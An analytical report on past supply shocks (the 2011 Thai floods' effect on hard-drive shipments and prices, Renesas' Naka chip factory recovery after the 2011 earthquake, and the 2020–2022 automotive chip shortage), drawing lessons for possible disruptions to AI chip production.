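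Shipments fell short in the second half of 2012 because demand fell. In the flood quarter, shipments had dropped while prices jumped, as happens when supply is cut. In the third quarter of 2012, shipments fell 11% and the average price fell too, which points to weaker demand. Trendfocus, another market research firm, estimated that factories built more than 140 million drives that quarter and shipped about 138 million, according to StorageNewsletter's *138 Million HDDs Shipped in 3Q12* (2012). In July it had expected 164.8 million. IHS blamed weak PC sales, as consumers chose tablets and smartphones and companies kept their old machines longer.

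Part of this weakness may have been an after-effect of the floods. Trendfocus thought shipments of data-centre drives in the first half of 2012 had been a bubble that then burst. If buyers had stocked up for fear of another shortage, their orders would have made the second-quarter recovery look stronger and the later fall look worse.

Forecasts predicted a full recovery in hard-drive shipments that never happened, so they can mislead anyone who reads them as results. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* dates the recovery to September 2012, but the industry shipped 21% fewer drives that quarter than in the last quarter before the floods. IHS also forecast record shipments for 2012, though CDRinfo noted that the forecast covered only drives for computers. Total shipments that year were 577 million, below the 2010 record of 651 million.

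Drive shipments fell sharply and then recovered quickly. They went from 30% below trend to 9% below within two quarters, and Western Digital reported in August 2012 that it could meet the demand it expected. Over the three quarters of shortage, the industry shipped roughly 87 million fewer drives than the trend implies, or about half a quarter's output. The industry never made up this shortfall, because the customers had gone by the time the factories were ready.

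### Why the 2010 record still stands

IDC's forecast in early 2012 was for unit growth of 9.6% a year until 2016, eWeek reported, which would have meant almost a billion drives in 2016. Shipments fell instead, to 552 million in 2013, and apart from a small rise to 564 million in 2014 they kept falling. They were down to 404 million in 2017, according to StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Fell to 404 Million in 2017*, and 259 million in 2021, according to StorageNewsletter's *HDD Shipments Perfectly Flat Y/Y in 2021 at 259 Million Units* (2022). The motor maker Nidec, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated about 125 million for the year to March 2025, less than a fifth of the record. (Some trade articles date the 651 million to 2012, which makes the floods look like a brief interruption before a new peak.)

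The floods probably did not cause the later decline, because the quarterly data show that it began when factories had spare capacity and prices were falling. Annual totals alone could suggest otherwise, since 2010 was the last full year before the floods. The storage consultancy Coughlin Associates, quoted in CDRinfo's *HDDs Shipments Increased In 2014* (2015), also attributed the first losses to the floods and later ones to the move from laptops to tablets. That move began before the floods. Tablet shipments almost quadrupled in 2011, according to figures that Rosenthal quoted in *Storage roundup July 2012* (DSHR's Blog, 2012).

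Solid-state drives, which store data on flash memory chips and have no moving parts, matter more to the decline in hard-drive shipments in later years than in 2012. Their shipments grew by 3.4 million, to 10.6 million, between the second and third quarters of 2012, according to StorageNewsletter's *SSD Shipments Reached 10.5 Million in 3Q12, 48% Quarterly Growth*. Hard-drive shipments fell by 18 million over the same period, so solid-state drives could account for only about a fifth of the fall even if every additional one replaced a hard drive. By 2017, StorageNewsletter was attributing the long decline to solid-state drives. Expensive hard drives may have encouraged some buyers to switch earlier, but that effect would be very hard to separate from the effect of falling flash prices.

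Drive counts are also a poor measure of how much storage the industry supplied. In 2011, makers shipped about 350 exabytes of disk storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes), according to a Western Digital briefing that Rosenthal cited. The total was 529 exabytes in 2014, according to StorageNewsletter's *564 Million HDDs Shipped in 2014* (2015), and 1,338 in 2021. The total capacity shipped therefore grew by 14–15% a year throughout a decade in which the number of drives fell by more than half. The average drive held about 0.6 terabytes in 2011 and more than 5 in 2021.

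That was still much slower than before. Unit shipments grew about 10% a year from 1996 to 2010, according to the Computer History Museum's *1996*, and Western Digital said the amount of data that fits on a given area of disc had been growing 40% a year. Together, these rates suggest that total capacity had been growing roughly 50% a year. Capacity shipped is therefore a case of slower growth, though annual totals are too coarse to show how much the flood quarter contributed.

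Demand for storage capacity has outlasted demand for hard drives in PCs. In 2025, hard drives still accounted for nearly three times as many bits shipped as solid-state drives, according to DSHR's Blog (2025). Data centres are now buying so much storage, partly for AI, that IDC expects hard drives to stay scarce through 2026 and probably 2027. An industry can therefore fall short of demand even when its unit shipments are far below their record.

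### Higher prices and fewer makers

*HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012) reported that the average price of a drive rose from about $51 before the floods to $66 in the last quarter of 2011 and stayed there in the first quarter of 2012. Western Digital's average price rose by half, from $46 to $69. *High Prices Generate Record Revenue for HDD Market in 1Q12* (StorageNewsletter) put the industry's revenue at a record $9.6 billion in the first quarter of 2012. The industry shipped 17% fewer drives that quarter than it had just before the floods, so revenue alone would have looked like a boom.

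By the end of 2012, the average price was still 20% above its pre-flood level, although the factories had recovered and makers had unsold stock. In the meantime, Seagate had bought Samsung's drive business and Western Digital had bought Hitachi's, which left three makers. The top two held 62% of the market in the quarter before the floods and 85% in the first quarter of 2012. Western Digital had signed its deal in March 2011, seven months before the floods, so the disaster did not cause that merger. Because of the floods, though, the new owners took over when customers were desperate for drives.

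Many PC companies then signed long-term contracts that guaranteed deliveries at prices about 20% above the pre-flood level. According to Eddy, IHS argued that prices would stay high even if all these contracts ended by the close of 2012. Prices would have had to fall 6% a quarter for four quarters in a row to return to the old level, which had not happened in the previous three years. IHS therefore did not expect pre-flood prices until 2014. The merged companies probably competed less than before, but the Chinese government had required Western Digital to run Hitachi's former business as an independent competitor for at least two years.

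The pre-flood price was also unusually low. Western Digital's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had fallen from 24.4% to 18.8% in the year to July 2011, and the company blamed aggressive pricing. IDC described the shortage as an opportunity for makers to reverse price cuts that had gone too far since 2009, and they took it. Seagate's margin rose from 19.3% before the floods to 33% in the second quarter of 2012. With unchanged production costs, that alone would raise prices by 20%. (Average prices also rise when a company sells more of its expensive models, so they are not a pure measure of inflation.)

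The floods caused a sudden jump in drive prices that had only partly faded after five quarters. The loss of factories explains the jump, but the mergers, the contracts and the end of a price war explain much of why it lasted.

### The price of a gigabyte

Storage had been getting cheaper for decades because each new generation of drives held more data at about the same price. People in the industry call this trend Kryder's law, but they disagree about how fast prices fall. Gwern takes the law to mean that prices halve every twelve months. Rosenthal describes a widespread belief in early 2011 that prices fell by 30–40% a year.

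Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, reported paying 11 cents per gigabyte in January 2009 and 4.4 cents in September 2011, a fall of 29% a year. This fits the growth in disc density better than either of the other figures. If drives hold 40% more data each year and cost the same, the price per gigabyte falls by 29%, not 40%, because 1 divided by 1.4 is 0.71.

#### Gwern's estimate of two years

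Gwern estimated the setback from retail prices. In March 2011 he bought a 1.5-terabyte drive, one of the cheapest available for its size, for $51. If prices had halved on schedule, a similar drive would have cost about $25 a year later, but it cost about $100. That was four times the expected price, or two halvings, so he concluded that the floods had set progress back by two years.

Gwern then checked whether prices fell unusually fast once production resumed, since research on better drives had presumably continued during the floods. A 3-terabyte drive fell from $200 in March 2012 to $150 in August, which was roughly the old rate, but from a much higher starting price. He inferred that prices had resumed their old trend without making up the two lost years, and he published predictions for the next two years. The table converts his predictions, and the prices he later recorded, into dollars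 per terabyte.

| Date | Predicted | Actual | Actual as a multiple of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | $38 | $45 | 1.2 |
| August 2013 | $25 | $43 | 1.7 |
| March 2014 | $19 | $33 | 1.8 |
| August 2014 | $13 | $30 | 2.4 |

The predictions allowed for two lost years and no catch-up but were still too optimistic. Gwern concluded that he had underestimated the slowdown and suggested that the mergers might have reduced the pressure to cut prices.

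Most of the error, however, came from his assumption that prices halve every year, a steeper decline than bulk buyers had experienced. If the August 2012 price of $50 per terabyte had fallen by 29% a year, Backblaze's pre-flood rate, it would have reached $25 by August 2014. The actual price was $30, only 1.2 times that, so the slower decline after the floods explains only part of the error.

The same assumption affects his estimate of the setback. With prices falling 29% a year, the $51 drive would have cost $36 by March 2012, and the gap between $36 and $100 equals about three years of price declines. Gwern's two-year estimate therefore rests on one shopper's prices near the peak of the shortage and one assumed rate of decline.

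#### Backblaze's two flat years

Measuring how long the price took to return to its old low is safer because it does not require assuming a trend. Backblaze's cost was 4.4 cents in September 2011, rose as high as 6.4 cents, and did not return to 4.4 cents until September 2013. Backblaze recalled that early commentators had expected the market to recover within three months to a year, and that nobody had predicted it would take two years.

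Backblaze had to work hard to pay even as little as 6.4 cents. The Hitachi drive it had been buying for about $130 cost $249 in November 2011. Backblaze changed manufacturers, bought external drives and removed their cases, and asked friends, relatives and customers to buy drives for it in shops. It spent $2.31 million over the two years, and estimated that it would have spent $2.92 million without these measures and $1.78 million if prices had kept falling as before. By these estimates, the measures saved it slightly more than half of the extra cost.

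Buyers in September 2013 were paying the price of September 2011, so prices were two years behind trend. How far above trend they were depends on how fast they would otherwise have fallen. They ended at 1.6 times the trend (1 ÷ 0.8²) if they would have fallen by 20% a year, and at 2.8 times (1 ÷ 0.6²) if they would have fallen by 40% a year. The delay is two years in both cases, so a forecaster can use it without settling the argument over Kryder's law, provided that prices would have kept falling at some steady rate.

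Gwern's retail prices give a longer delay by this method. His March 2011 drive provided about 29 gigabytes per dollar, and the cheapest drives he recorded did not match that until March 2014. Three years is probably too long as a general estimate, since he started from a single bargain, but it suggests that the two-year delay was not unique to Backblaze.

#### Rosenthal's earlier slowdown

Rosenthal disputes that the floods broke the trend. In 2014 he and Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, reviewed disk prices and found that the slowing began in 2010, before the floods. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what it would have if Kryder's law had continued from 2010. Such large multiples depend heavily on the assumed rate of price decline. Rosenthal and Gupta's projections for 2020, 130 to 300 times the old trend, are consistent with the 2014 figure only if the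 old trend roughly halved prices every year, as Gwern also assumed.

The dating has good technical support. Western Digital said in 2012 that density growth had slowed from 40% to 20% a year because the recording method in use was approaching its limits. If drive prices stay constant, 20% growth in density lowers the price of a gigabyte by 17% a year. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell at a similar rate, by 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, or 14% a year. Slower technical progress can therefore account for most of the slower fall in prices after the recovery, and the floods did not cause the recording method's limits.

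Backblaze's costs seem to contradict Rosenthal, since they fell from about 6 cents in January 2011 to 4.4 cents in September, faster than in the two years before. The price war could reconcile the two, because makers were accepting thinner margins in 2011 and prices could keep falling for a while even as the technology improved more slowly. When the floods and mergers restored the margins, the slowdown affected buyers all at once. This is an inference from the companies' accounts, but it would also explain why so many people dated the break to October 2011.

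The price of a gigabyte therefore stopped falling for about two years, and its decline had already begun to slow before then. Lost production can explain high prices until roughly the middle of 2012, when Western Digital had restored most of its capacity, but the mergers and contracts are a better explanation for the following year. If prices would otherwise have fallen by 17–29% a year, the pause left them 1.4 to 2 times as high in September 2013 as they would have been without it.

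Extending the 29% trend to 2017 would greatly overstate the floods' effect. Backblaze was paying about 3 cents per gigabyte in January 2017, or nearer 2.5 cents on Rosenthal's reading of the company's graph for that year. Either price puts storage about four years behind the pre-flood trend. About two years of that lag built up after September 2013, when the factories had long been running again, so the floods can't have caused that part.

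## Renesas after the 2011 earthquake: a damaged chip factory restored within months

On 11 March 2011, seven months before the Thai floods, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake damaged Renesas Electronics' chip factory at Naka, about 130 kilometres north-east of Tokyo. The factory made about a fifth of the world's car microcontrollers. Renesas restarted mass production there in June, and by mid-September it could supply as many of Naka's products as before the earthquake, though it needed other factories to do so. Returning to the old level of supply is a much easier target for car chips than for AI chips.

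### What Naka made and what broke

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, and a car of 2011 contained about 50 or more. Renesas had 44% of the world market for car microcontrollers, and its Naka factory alone had 20% (Matsuo 2015, *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*). Nearly half of the company's car microcontrollers therefore came from Naka, although the factory had only about 15% of Renesas's total capacity.

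The factory had two production lines. The older one made the car microcontrollers on 200 mm wafers, using 90 to 130 nm processes that were already mature in 2011. The newer one made mainly mobile-phone chips on 300 mm wafers, using processes down to 40 nm.

Accounts of the damage differ in tone. Matsuo describes collapsed walls and ceilings, clean rooms that people could enter in street shoes, and hundreds of precision machines partly or completely destroyed. In an open letter of 28 March, *Renesas updates on Japanese manufacturing*, Renesas' president Yasushi Akao wrote that the building was safe and that the machines had not shifted far, although many had internal damage.

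Both accounts can be right, because a chip-making machine can stay in place and still be unusable. Toshiba (2025) reports that at its own chip factory in Iwate, further north, the same earthquake broke quartz parts in the furnaces, insulators in the machines that implant charged atoms in silicon, positioning units in the machines that print patterns, and the ducts that carry off hazardous fumes. Engineers can repair this kind of damage in weeks or months, whereas building a new factory takes years.

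The earthquake stopped eight Renesas plants in all. Two weeks later, Renesas reported that seven were restarting and only Naka was still shut.

### The recovery, date by date

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The earthquake stops the factory |
| 23 and 25 April | Test production begins on the 200 mm and 300 mm lines |
| 1 and 6 June | Mass production resumes on the two lines |
| End of July (plan) | Wafer input returns to its old level, counting other factories |
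| End of August (plan) | Naka's first new chips reach customers |
| Mid-September | Supply returns to its old level, counting other factories |

Renesas kept bringing its schedule forward. On 21 March it expected to need six months to restart mass production. A week later it was aiming for July, and by late April for 15 June. On 11 May it announced that supply should return to its old level by the end of October, and on 10 June it moved that date to the end of September. It met the new target about two weeks early, according to its November 2011 letter to shareholders.

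The first official estimate of the shutdown was twice as long as the actual shutdown. Early forecasts for hard drives erred in the other direction, but mostly because they misjudged demand and prices. Engineers' estimates of repair time may be too cautious in the first weeks, before anyone has opened the machines. Repairs at Naka also cost less than feared, and Renesas (2011) released 11.1 billion yen it had set aside for disaster losses.

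### Wafers in, chips out

Renesas could have named three different dates for its recovery: the restart of mass production, the return of wafer input to its old level, and the return of supply. They span more than three months because a wafer takes about two months to go through the fab, and packaging and testing come after that. The May schedule allowed about three months from wafer input to delivery. (Matsuo dates the first shipments to 1 August, which leaves only the two months in the fab.)

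This lag protects buyers at first. Akao expected finished stock and part-made wafers to cover about 70% of orders for Naka's products due by the end of May. The lag later delays the return of supply, because a fab that restarts with an empty line delivers nothing for two or three months. Naka went without mass production for 12 weeks, but the May schedule put the first deliveries of newly made chips more than five months after the earthquake.

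An earthquake also ruins wafers that are partway through the line. After another earthquake hit Naka in March 2022, Renesas restored full wafer-input capacity within ten days, but it put the loss at about two weeks of production on the 200 mm line and three weeks on the 300 mm line (*Impact of the March 16 Earthquake in the Coast of Fukushima Prefecture*, Renesas, 2022). Counting only the days until a fab returns to full capacity therefore understates the chips lost.

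The 2011 dates give a rough estimate of the total loss. If wafer input was zero until the start of June and then rose evenly to its old level by the end of July, Naka's customers lost three to four months of its production. For car microcontrollers, that is about 6% of annual world output, or less if rival makers produced more.

### Why it was fast

Renesas could repair its building, and carmakers, electronics companies, equipment makers and builders sent up to 2,500 people a day to help, working around the clock. Matsuo credits this effort with cutting the time to restart from six months to three. The carmakers had a strong motive to help because they could not get the same chips anywhere else.

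The number of helpers may not fully explain Naka's quick recovery. Toshiba's Iwate factory returned to its normal operating rate in 80 days, about the time Naka needed just to resume mass production. But Toshiba did this partly by abandoning an old line for small wafers and repairing only the newer one. Some capacity may therefore never return after an earthquake, even when the recovery looks complete.

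Replacing Naka's production elsewhere was slower than repairing the factory. According to Evertiq's *Renesas restarts Naka operations ahead of schedule* (2011), Renesas moved some work to its own plants at Saijo, Tsugaru and Tsuruoka and, starting in April, some to outside foundries. GlobalFoundries took on car microcontrollers, and TSMC took on products from the newer line. In June, three months after the earthquake, these plants and foundries were replacing only 10% of Naka's former capacity.

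Although the chips were old, Renesas could not easily move their production to other factories. It had inherited its factories from Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, and each group had its own production methods, so even a plant with the same wafer size and line width could not easily take over a product. Car-industry buyers also certify individual production lines and require about one defect or fewer per million chips. These buyers could not easily switch to a rival's microcontroller either, because they would have had to rewrite the software and readjust the timing of the whole system. Renesas chose GlobalFoundries because that company had taken over an old Hitachi fab that some Renesas engineers knew.

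Renesas expected other factories to provide 50% of Naka's former capacity by October. If they did, and total supply was back at its old level, Naka was supplying only about half of what it used to. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reported in June that the return to the old level would depend largely on outsourcing, although faster repairs at Naka were the main reason for the earlier date. The mid-September date therefore refers to the recovery of supply to customers, and the factory itself may have taken longer to recover.

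### Toyota's lost cars

Toyota had tried to avoid depending on a single supplier, cutting Denso's share of its electronic control system purchases from 74% in 1992 to 44% in 2007. But after the earthquake, it turned out that all its direct suppliers of these systems bought the same microcontrollers from Naka. Honda was in the same position. AI chip designers' shared dependence on TSMC is a similar weak point.

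Matsuo gives the change in the number of cars each company made in Japan, compared with the same month of 2010:

| Month in 2011 | Toyota | Nissan | Honda | All makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | −62.7% | −52.4% | −62.9% | −57.3% |
| April | −78.4% | −48.7% | −81.0% | −60.1% |
| May | −54.4% | +0.8% | −53.4% | −30.9% |
| June | −15.9% | +1.9% | −50.6% | −13.9% |
| July | −12.5% | +15.3% | −18.5% | −8.9% |
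| August | +11.9% | −2.5% | −17.2% | +1.8% |
| September | +1.2% | −6.7% | −21.2% | −4.5% |
| October | +33.5% | +32.9% | +18.3% | +20.3% |
| November | +5.1% | +25.1% | −37.8% | +4.5% |
| December | +16.7% | +24.6% | +10.8% | +13.4% |

Matsuo concludes that Toyota needed at least three months to recover, Nissan two and Honda four, and suggests that dependence on Naka may explain the difference. Honda's fall in November came from the Thai floods. Toyota's revenue fell 17.2% in the six months to September. Its *TMC Announces First Half Fiscal Year 2012 Financial Results* (2011) shows an operating loss of 32.6 billion yen, compared with a profit of 323.1 billion yen a year earlier.

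The microcontroller shortage probably caused only part of this loss. Toyota closed all its Japanese factories for two weeks, then listed 500 parts that would be hard to get. Of these, 150 were still missing in April and 30 in May. Toyota's output was lowest in April, when Renesas still expected to fill most orders for Naka's chips from stock. By August, Toyota was making more cars than a year earlier, although Naka's new chips had barely begun to arrive. It must have relied on stocks and other sources through the summer.

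By a rough count, Japanese carmakers had made up less than a quarter of their lost production by the end of 2011. Measured against an average month in 2010, they lost about 1.8 months of production in the months when output was down and regained about 0.4 months in the others. The count is rough because it treats 2010 as a normal year and leaves out any production recovered after 2011.

### How far the losses spread

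Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used the earthquake to study how losses spread from one company to another. They looked at American subsidiaries of Japanese multinationals, which import many of their parts from Japan. In the months after the earthquake, the subsidiaries' output fell roughly in proportion to their imports. They apparently had almost no way to replace the missing parts at short notice, even though they could still get everything else they needed.

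In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues traced the links between Japanese companies and found losses among both the customers and the suppliers of firms in the disaster area, as well as among companies only indirectly linked to those firms. They estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year.

The result from the American subsidiaries matters more for a compute shock, because a server maker that has run out of AI processors cannot finish its servers by buying more of other parts. Once stocks are gone, a given percentage loss of processors should therefore cause a similar percentage loss of servers, as long as processors are the scarcest input.

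### Later shocks at the same factory

Naka has since been through several more earthquakes and a fire.

| Event at Naka | Recovery of production capacity |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, March 2011 | 12 weeks to resume mass production; 20 weeks planned for full wafer input, counting other factories |
| Earthquake, November 2016 | 3 days |
| Earthquake, February 2021 | 8 days |
| Fire, March 2021 | Half by the end of April and all by the end of May, as forecast in April |
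| Earthquake, March 2022 | 10 days |

The November 2016 figure comes from Renesas and the February 2021 figure from Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*. AutoTechInsight's *Renesas expects to restore full operational capacity at fire-hit plant in Japan* gives the forecast for recovery from the fire.

After 2011, Renesas aimed to make the Naka factory able to resume production within a month of an equally strong earthquake. *CSR Report 2012* (Renesas, 2012) lists reinforced clean-room walls and ceilings, stronger ducts, better anchoring and separate protection for each type of machine. The recoveries of 2021 and 2022 don't prove that these measures worked, because both earthquakes were far weaker than the one in 2011 and the factory would probably have recovered faster than in 2011 even without the improvements.

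Toshiba's experience has the same problem. Its factories took 80 days to recover from the 2011 earthquake, 36 days from one in 2022 and 35 days from one in 2024, but the ground shook less than half as hard at the sites hit in the two later earthquakes.

Comparing machines within one factory is more informative because they all went through the same shaking. At Toshiba's Oita factory in 2022, reinforced ducts and ceilings largely held, and an early-warning system stopped the pattern-printing machines before the main tremor arrived. Quartz parts broke again in furnaces that did not yet have shock-absorbing platforms. Utilities were running within a day and most machines within two weeks, but the factory needed 36 days to recover because replacement quartz parts were slow to arrive. Preparation seems to help, but a shortage of a single spare part can still double the length of an outage.

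The smaller accident of March 2021, a fire, disrupted Naka for longer than the earthquake a month before, possibly because protection against shaking does little against fire. The fire also came during the 2020–2022 chip shortage, when buyers had little stock in reserve.

Recovery across the region depended on the type of damage. METI, Japan's industry ministry, found that factory output in the disaster area was 6.8% lower in December 2011 than a year earlier, a decline not much worse than in the country as a whole. In the districts the tsunami flooded, output was still down 51.5%. Naka's quick recovery is therefore a guide to how fast fabs recover from earthquake shaking, but not from being destroyed by a disaster or war.

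### A temporary outage, measured against a nearly flat trend

The supply of Naka's products has the shape of a temporary outage, with a deep fall and a return to the old level after six months. The company's total sales look quite different:

| Quarter of 2011 | Renesas' chip sales (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| January–March | 249.5 |
| April–June | 184.0 |
| July–September | 218.2 |
| October–December | 198.0 |

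The first three figures are from Renesas' *FY12/3 Q2 Financial Results* (2011) and the last is from Renesas (2012). Sales were weak in the autumn because the world economy was slowing, the yen was strong and Renesas' customers were selling fewer conventional mobile phones. The Thai floods also reduced demand for its chips. From these figures alone, an analyst might wrongly conclude that the factory's production had fallen again.

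Car microcontrollers are a better test, because carmakers still wanted them. According to Renesas' *Annual Report 2012* (2012), their sales plunged in April–June 2011 but almost matched the previous year's total over the twelve months to March 2012. Sales in the later quarters must therefore have been higher than a year earlier, making up much of the lost revenue. Some of those chips probably went into storage rather than into cars, since Renesas was urging customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of stock. Customers did not leave in large numbers. Renesas had 44% of the car microcontroller market in 2010 and reported a 42% share in August 2012.

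Naka therefore looks like a full recovery, partly because its output before the earthquake was close to the trend it would have followed without the shock. The factory made established products with settled processes, and customers needed roughly as many each year as the year before. If demand was growing by, say, 5% a year, a return to the old level after six months would have left supply only about 2% below trend.

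AI chip production that grows 2.5-fold a year would rise by 58% in the same six months, so a return to the pre-shock level would leave it 37% below trend. If growth then resumed at the old rate, production in both industries would be half a year behind trend, but the shortfall would be large only for AI chips.

The AI industry could do better than this if companies kept building new fabs during the repairs. The new fabs would add the expected growth in the meantime, so output would return to its trend once the damaged fabs restarted. But repairs need many of the same engineers and machine makers as new fabs, and growth would pause if companies moved them to the damaged sites. The Naka recovery provides little evidence on which is more likely, because Renesas was closing old production lines and cutting investment in 2011.

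## The 2020–2022 chip shortage: more chips made, fewer cars built

From late 2020 until 2023, carmakers and many other manufacturers could not get all the chips they ordered. Yet chipmakers sold more chips in 2021 than in any earlier year, while car factories stood idle for lack of them. The shock therefore needs separate shapes for chips and cars, and can't be treated as a larger version of the Naka outage.

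### Chip output

Chip sales before the shortage peaked at 1.004 trillion units in 2018 (Semiconductor Industry Association, *More Than 1 Trillion Semiconductors Sold Annually for the First Time Ever*). Unit sales fell 8% in 2019 (IC Insights, *Semiconductor Units To Rebound, Exceed 1 Trillion Devices Again in 2020*, 2020) and rose 3% in 2020 (IC Insights, *Semiconductor Units Forecast To Exceed 1 Trillion Devices Again in 2021*, 2021). In 2021 they reached a record 1.15 trillion (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Semiconductor Sales, Units Shipped Reach All-Time Highs in 2021*).

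| Year | Chips sold | Chip sales | Silicon wafers shipped (million square inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8% fewer than in 2018 | $412 billion | 11,810 |
| 2020 | just under 1 trillion | $440 billion | 12,407 |
| 2021 | 1.15 trillion | $556 billion | 14,165 |
| 2022 | over 1 trillion | $574 billion | 14,713 |
| 2023 | nearly 1 trillion | $527 billion | 12,602 |

The 2020 unit count and the growth rate used to calculate 2019 sales come from Reuters' *Global chip sales hit record in 2021, will grow 8.8% in 2022* (2022). The later sales figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 3.2% in 2022 Despite Second-Half Slowdown* (2023) and *2024 Factbook* (2024), and the later unit counts come from the 2023 and 2024 editions of its *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*. The wafer figures come from SEMI (2024), the association of the chip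 industry's suppliers.

Wafer area is a useful check because a count of chips gives a one-cent diode the same weight as a processor. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics* contain no quarterly fall of even 1% between the start of 2020 and the third quarter of 2022. (They measure the blank wafers that chipmakers bought, so part of the increase may have gone into storage.)

Chipmakers were also running their fabs close to the limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) reports that the industry considers a fab full at 80% of capacity and that average use was above 95% from December 2020.

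The number of chips sold was rising but still below its earlier trend in 2021. It grew about 7% a year from 1998 to 2018, and at that rate it would have reached 1.23 trillion in 2021, 7% more than the industry sold. Most of this gap dates from 2019, when demand was weak. The gap was about 14% that year and had halved by 2021, when carmakers lost the most production. There was therefore no supply shock to chip output as a whole.

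In September 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce asked companies about the chips they found hardest to get. More than 150 replied, and the median buyer's demand for these chips was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, according to the department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. Wafer shipments had grown 20% over the same two years. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the mix of chips was more of a problem than the total. The shortages were concentrated in mature chips: microcontrollers made on processes between 40 and 250 nm, analogue chips that manage power and radio signals, and optical chips used in sensors.

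### How carmakers ran short

Some conditions for a shortage existed before the pandemic. The Department of Commerce notes that equipment for making older kinds of chips was already hard to get. According to Taiwan News, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said companies had begun hoarding chips because they feared the trade war between the United States and China.

In early 2020 carmakers closed their factories and cut their chip orders sharply. People working and studying at home bought more electronics, and over the year chip sales for computers rose strongly while chip sales for cars fell, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 503 SIA Reports on the State of the Semiconductor Industry* (2021). Chipmakers moved capacity to the products that were selling. American car production was back at its 2019 level by July, but other customers had taken the capacity carmakers had given up. From November 2020,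 car production fell below 2019 levels again and mostly stayed there until August 2022, according to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn’t Over (Yet)* (2022).

IC Insights accepts that this happened but thinks that a surge in carmakers' own demand mattered more. Chipmakers shipped 30% more integrated circuits to the car industry in 2021 than in 2020, and 27% more than in 2019, according to van Gerven's *The pandemic didn’t cause the automotive chip shortage*.

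Carmakers could receive more chips and still build fewer cars because each car needed more chips. The Chicago Fed reports that the average number of chips in a vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021. If that number grew at a constant rate, a 2021 car contained about 41% more chips than a 2019 car, and 27% more chips would have been enough for about 10% fewer cars. This estimate treats all chips as interchangeable, although a single missing microcontroller can keep a car from leaving the factory. Still, it roughly matches the actual loss in production without assuming any fall in chip supply.

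The timing also supports IC Insights' explanation. Monthly sales of car chips passed their old record in September 2020, two months before American car production began to fall, and stayed above it for at least the next 14 months. Cancelled orders may explain why carmakers had so few chips in stock at the end of 2020, but they cannot explain why the shortage lasted two more years.

Slow growth in mature-chip capacity better explains how long the shortage lasted. About 95% of the chips in a petrol or diesel car are mature chips. Analysts cited by the Chicago Fed put growth in mature capacity at 2% a year, compared with more than 10% for the chip industry as a whole. Chipmakers earn low returns on mature chips and prefer to invest in newer ones.

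Local outages made the shortage worse. In early 2021 a freeze closed fabs in Texas, and Renesas lost production at its Naka plant to an earthquake and then a fire. Taiwan had a drought, and Covid-19 lockdowns closed chip plants in several countries, including packaging plants in Malaysia. In normal times, buyers could have covered many of these interruptions from their own inventory.

### Waiting times, stocks and inflated orders

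Carmakers waited three to four months for chips before the pandemic and a year or longer in 2021 and 2022, according to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023). The average wait across all types of chip was still 25.5 weeks in October 2022, compared with a normal 10 to 14, according to Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook*. By then most buyers of phone, PC and data-centre chips were getting them in the usual time, but microcontrollers and power-management chips remained very scarce.

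The Department of Commerce found that the median buyer's stock of hard-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. With so little stock, a stoppage of two or three weeks at a foreign fab could close an American factory. Restocking would also have added to demand, because going from five days' supply back to 40 takes 35 days' worth of extra chips, or nearly 10% of a year's consumption.

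Buyers ordered far more than that. Euronews (2021) mentions a supplier that had received orders equivalent to 132 million cars. McKinsey's *Semiconductor shortage* projected that carmakers and their direct suppliers would order enough chips for about 120 million cars in 2022, roughly 45% more than the 83 million cars forecasters expected to be sold. A buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has good reason to inflate it, and chipmakers then cannot tell how much demand is real.

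It is less certain how many of these buyers built up stocks. Liu told TIME that TSMC was shipping more chips than its customers were selling in finished products, so someone had to be storing them. According to Verdict, he had staff identify which customers were in real need and redirected chips to them. The Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that the American government's survey found no evidence of hoarding. But the survey asked buyers about the chips they were struggling to find, which they were least likely to have stockpiled. Liu could see a wider range of products, and the large stocks that came to light in 2022 and 2023 support his account.

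### Counting the missing cars

S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage reduced production of cars and other light vehicles by more than 9.5 million in 2021, including 3.5 million in the third quarter. LMC Automotive, another forecaster, put the year's loss at 9.6 million, according to Autto's *Car industry confident chip crisis will ease by end of 2022* (2022).

The two estimates agree closely, but they could share an error because both depend on a judgment of how many cars would otherwise have been built. S&P compared carmakers' announcements of lost production with its own estimate of what they had planned to build, and LMC calculated the gap between actual output and what manufacturers should have made. If both firms were too optimistic about 2021, both would have overstated the loss. Announcements can also miss factories that keep running but more slowly than they could.

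Estimates made during 2021 were far lower. In July, Fitch Ratings expected a loss of 3.8 million cars, or 5% of annual output. In August, Ferdinand Dudenhöffer of the Center Automotive Research expected 5.2 million, according to The Economist's *Semiconductors pose an unwelcome roadblock for carmakers*. These forecasters had to guess how thousands of buyers and suppliers would behave, whereas Renesas' engineers, who overestimated their repair time in 2011, were judging damage to one building. The worst quarter of 2021 had also just begun.

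| Period | Vehicles lost to the chip shortage (S&P) | Share of output at the 2019 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | more than 9.5 million | 11% |
| 2022 | 3 million | 3% |
| First half of 2023 | 0.5 million | 1% |

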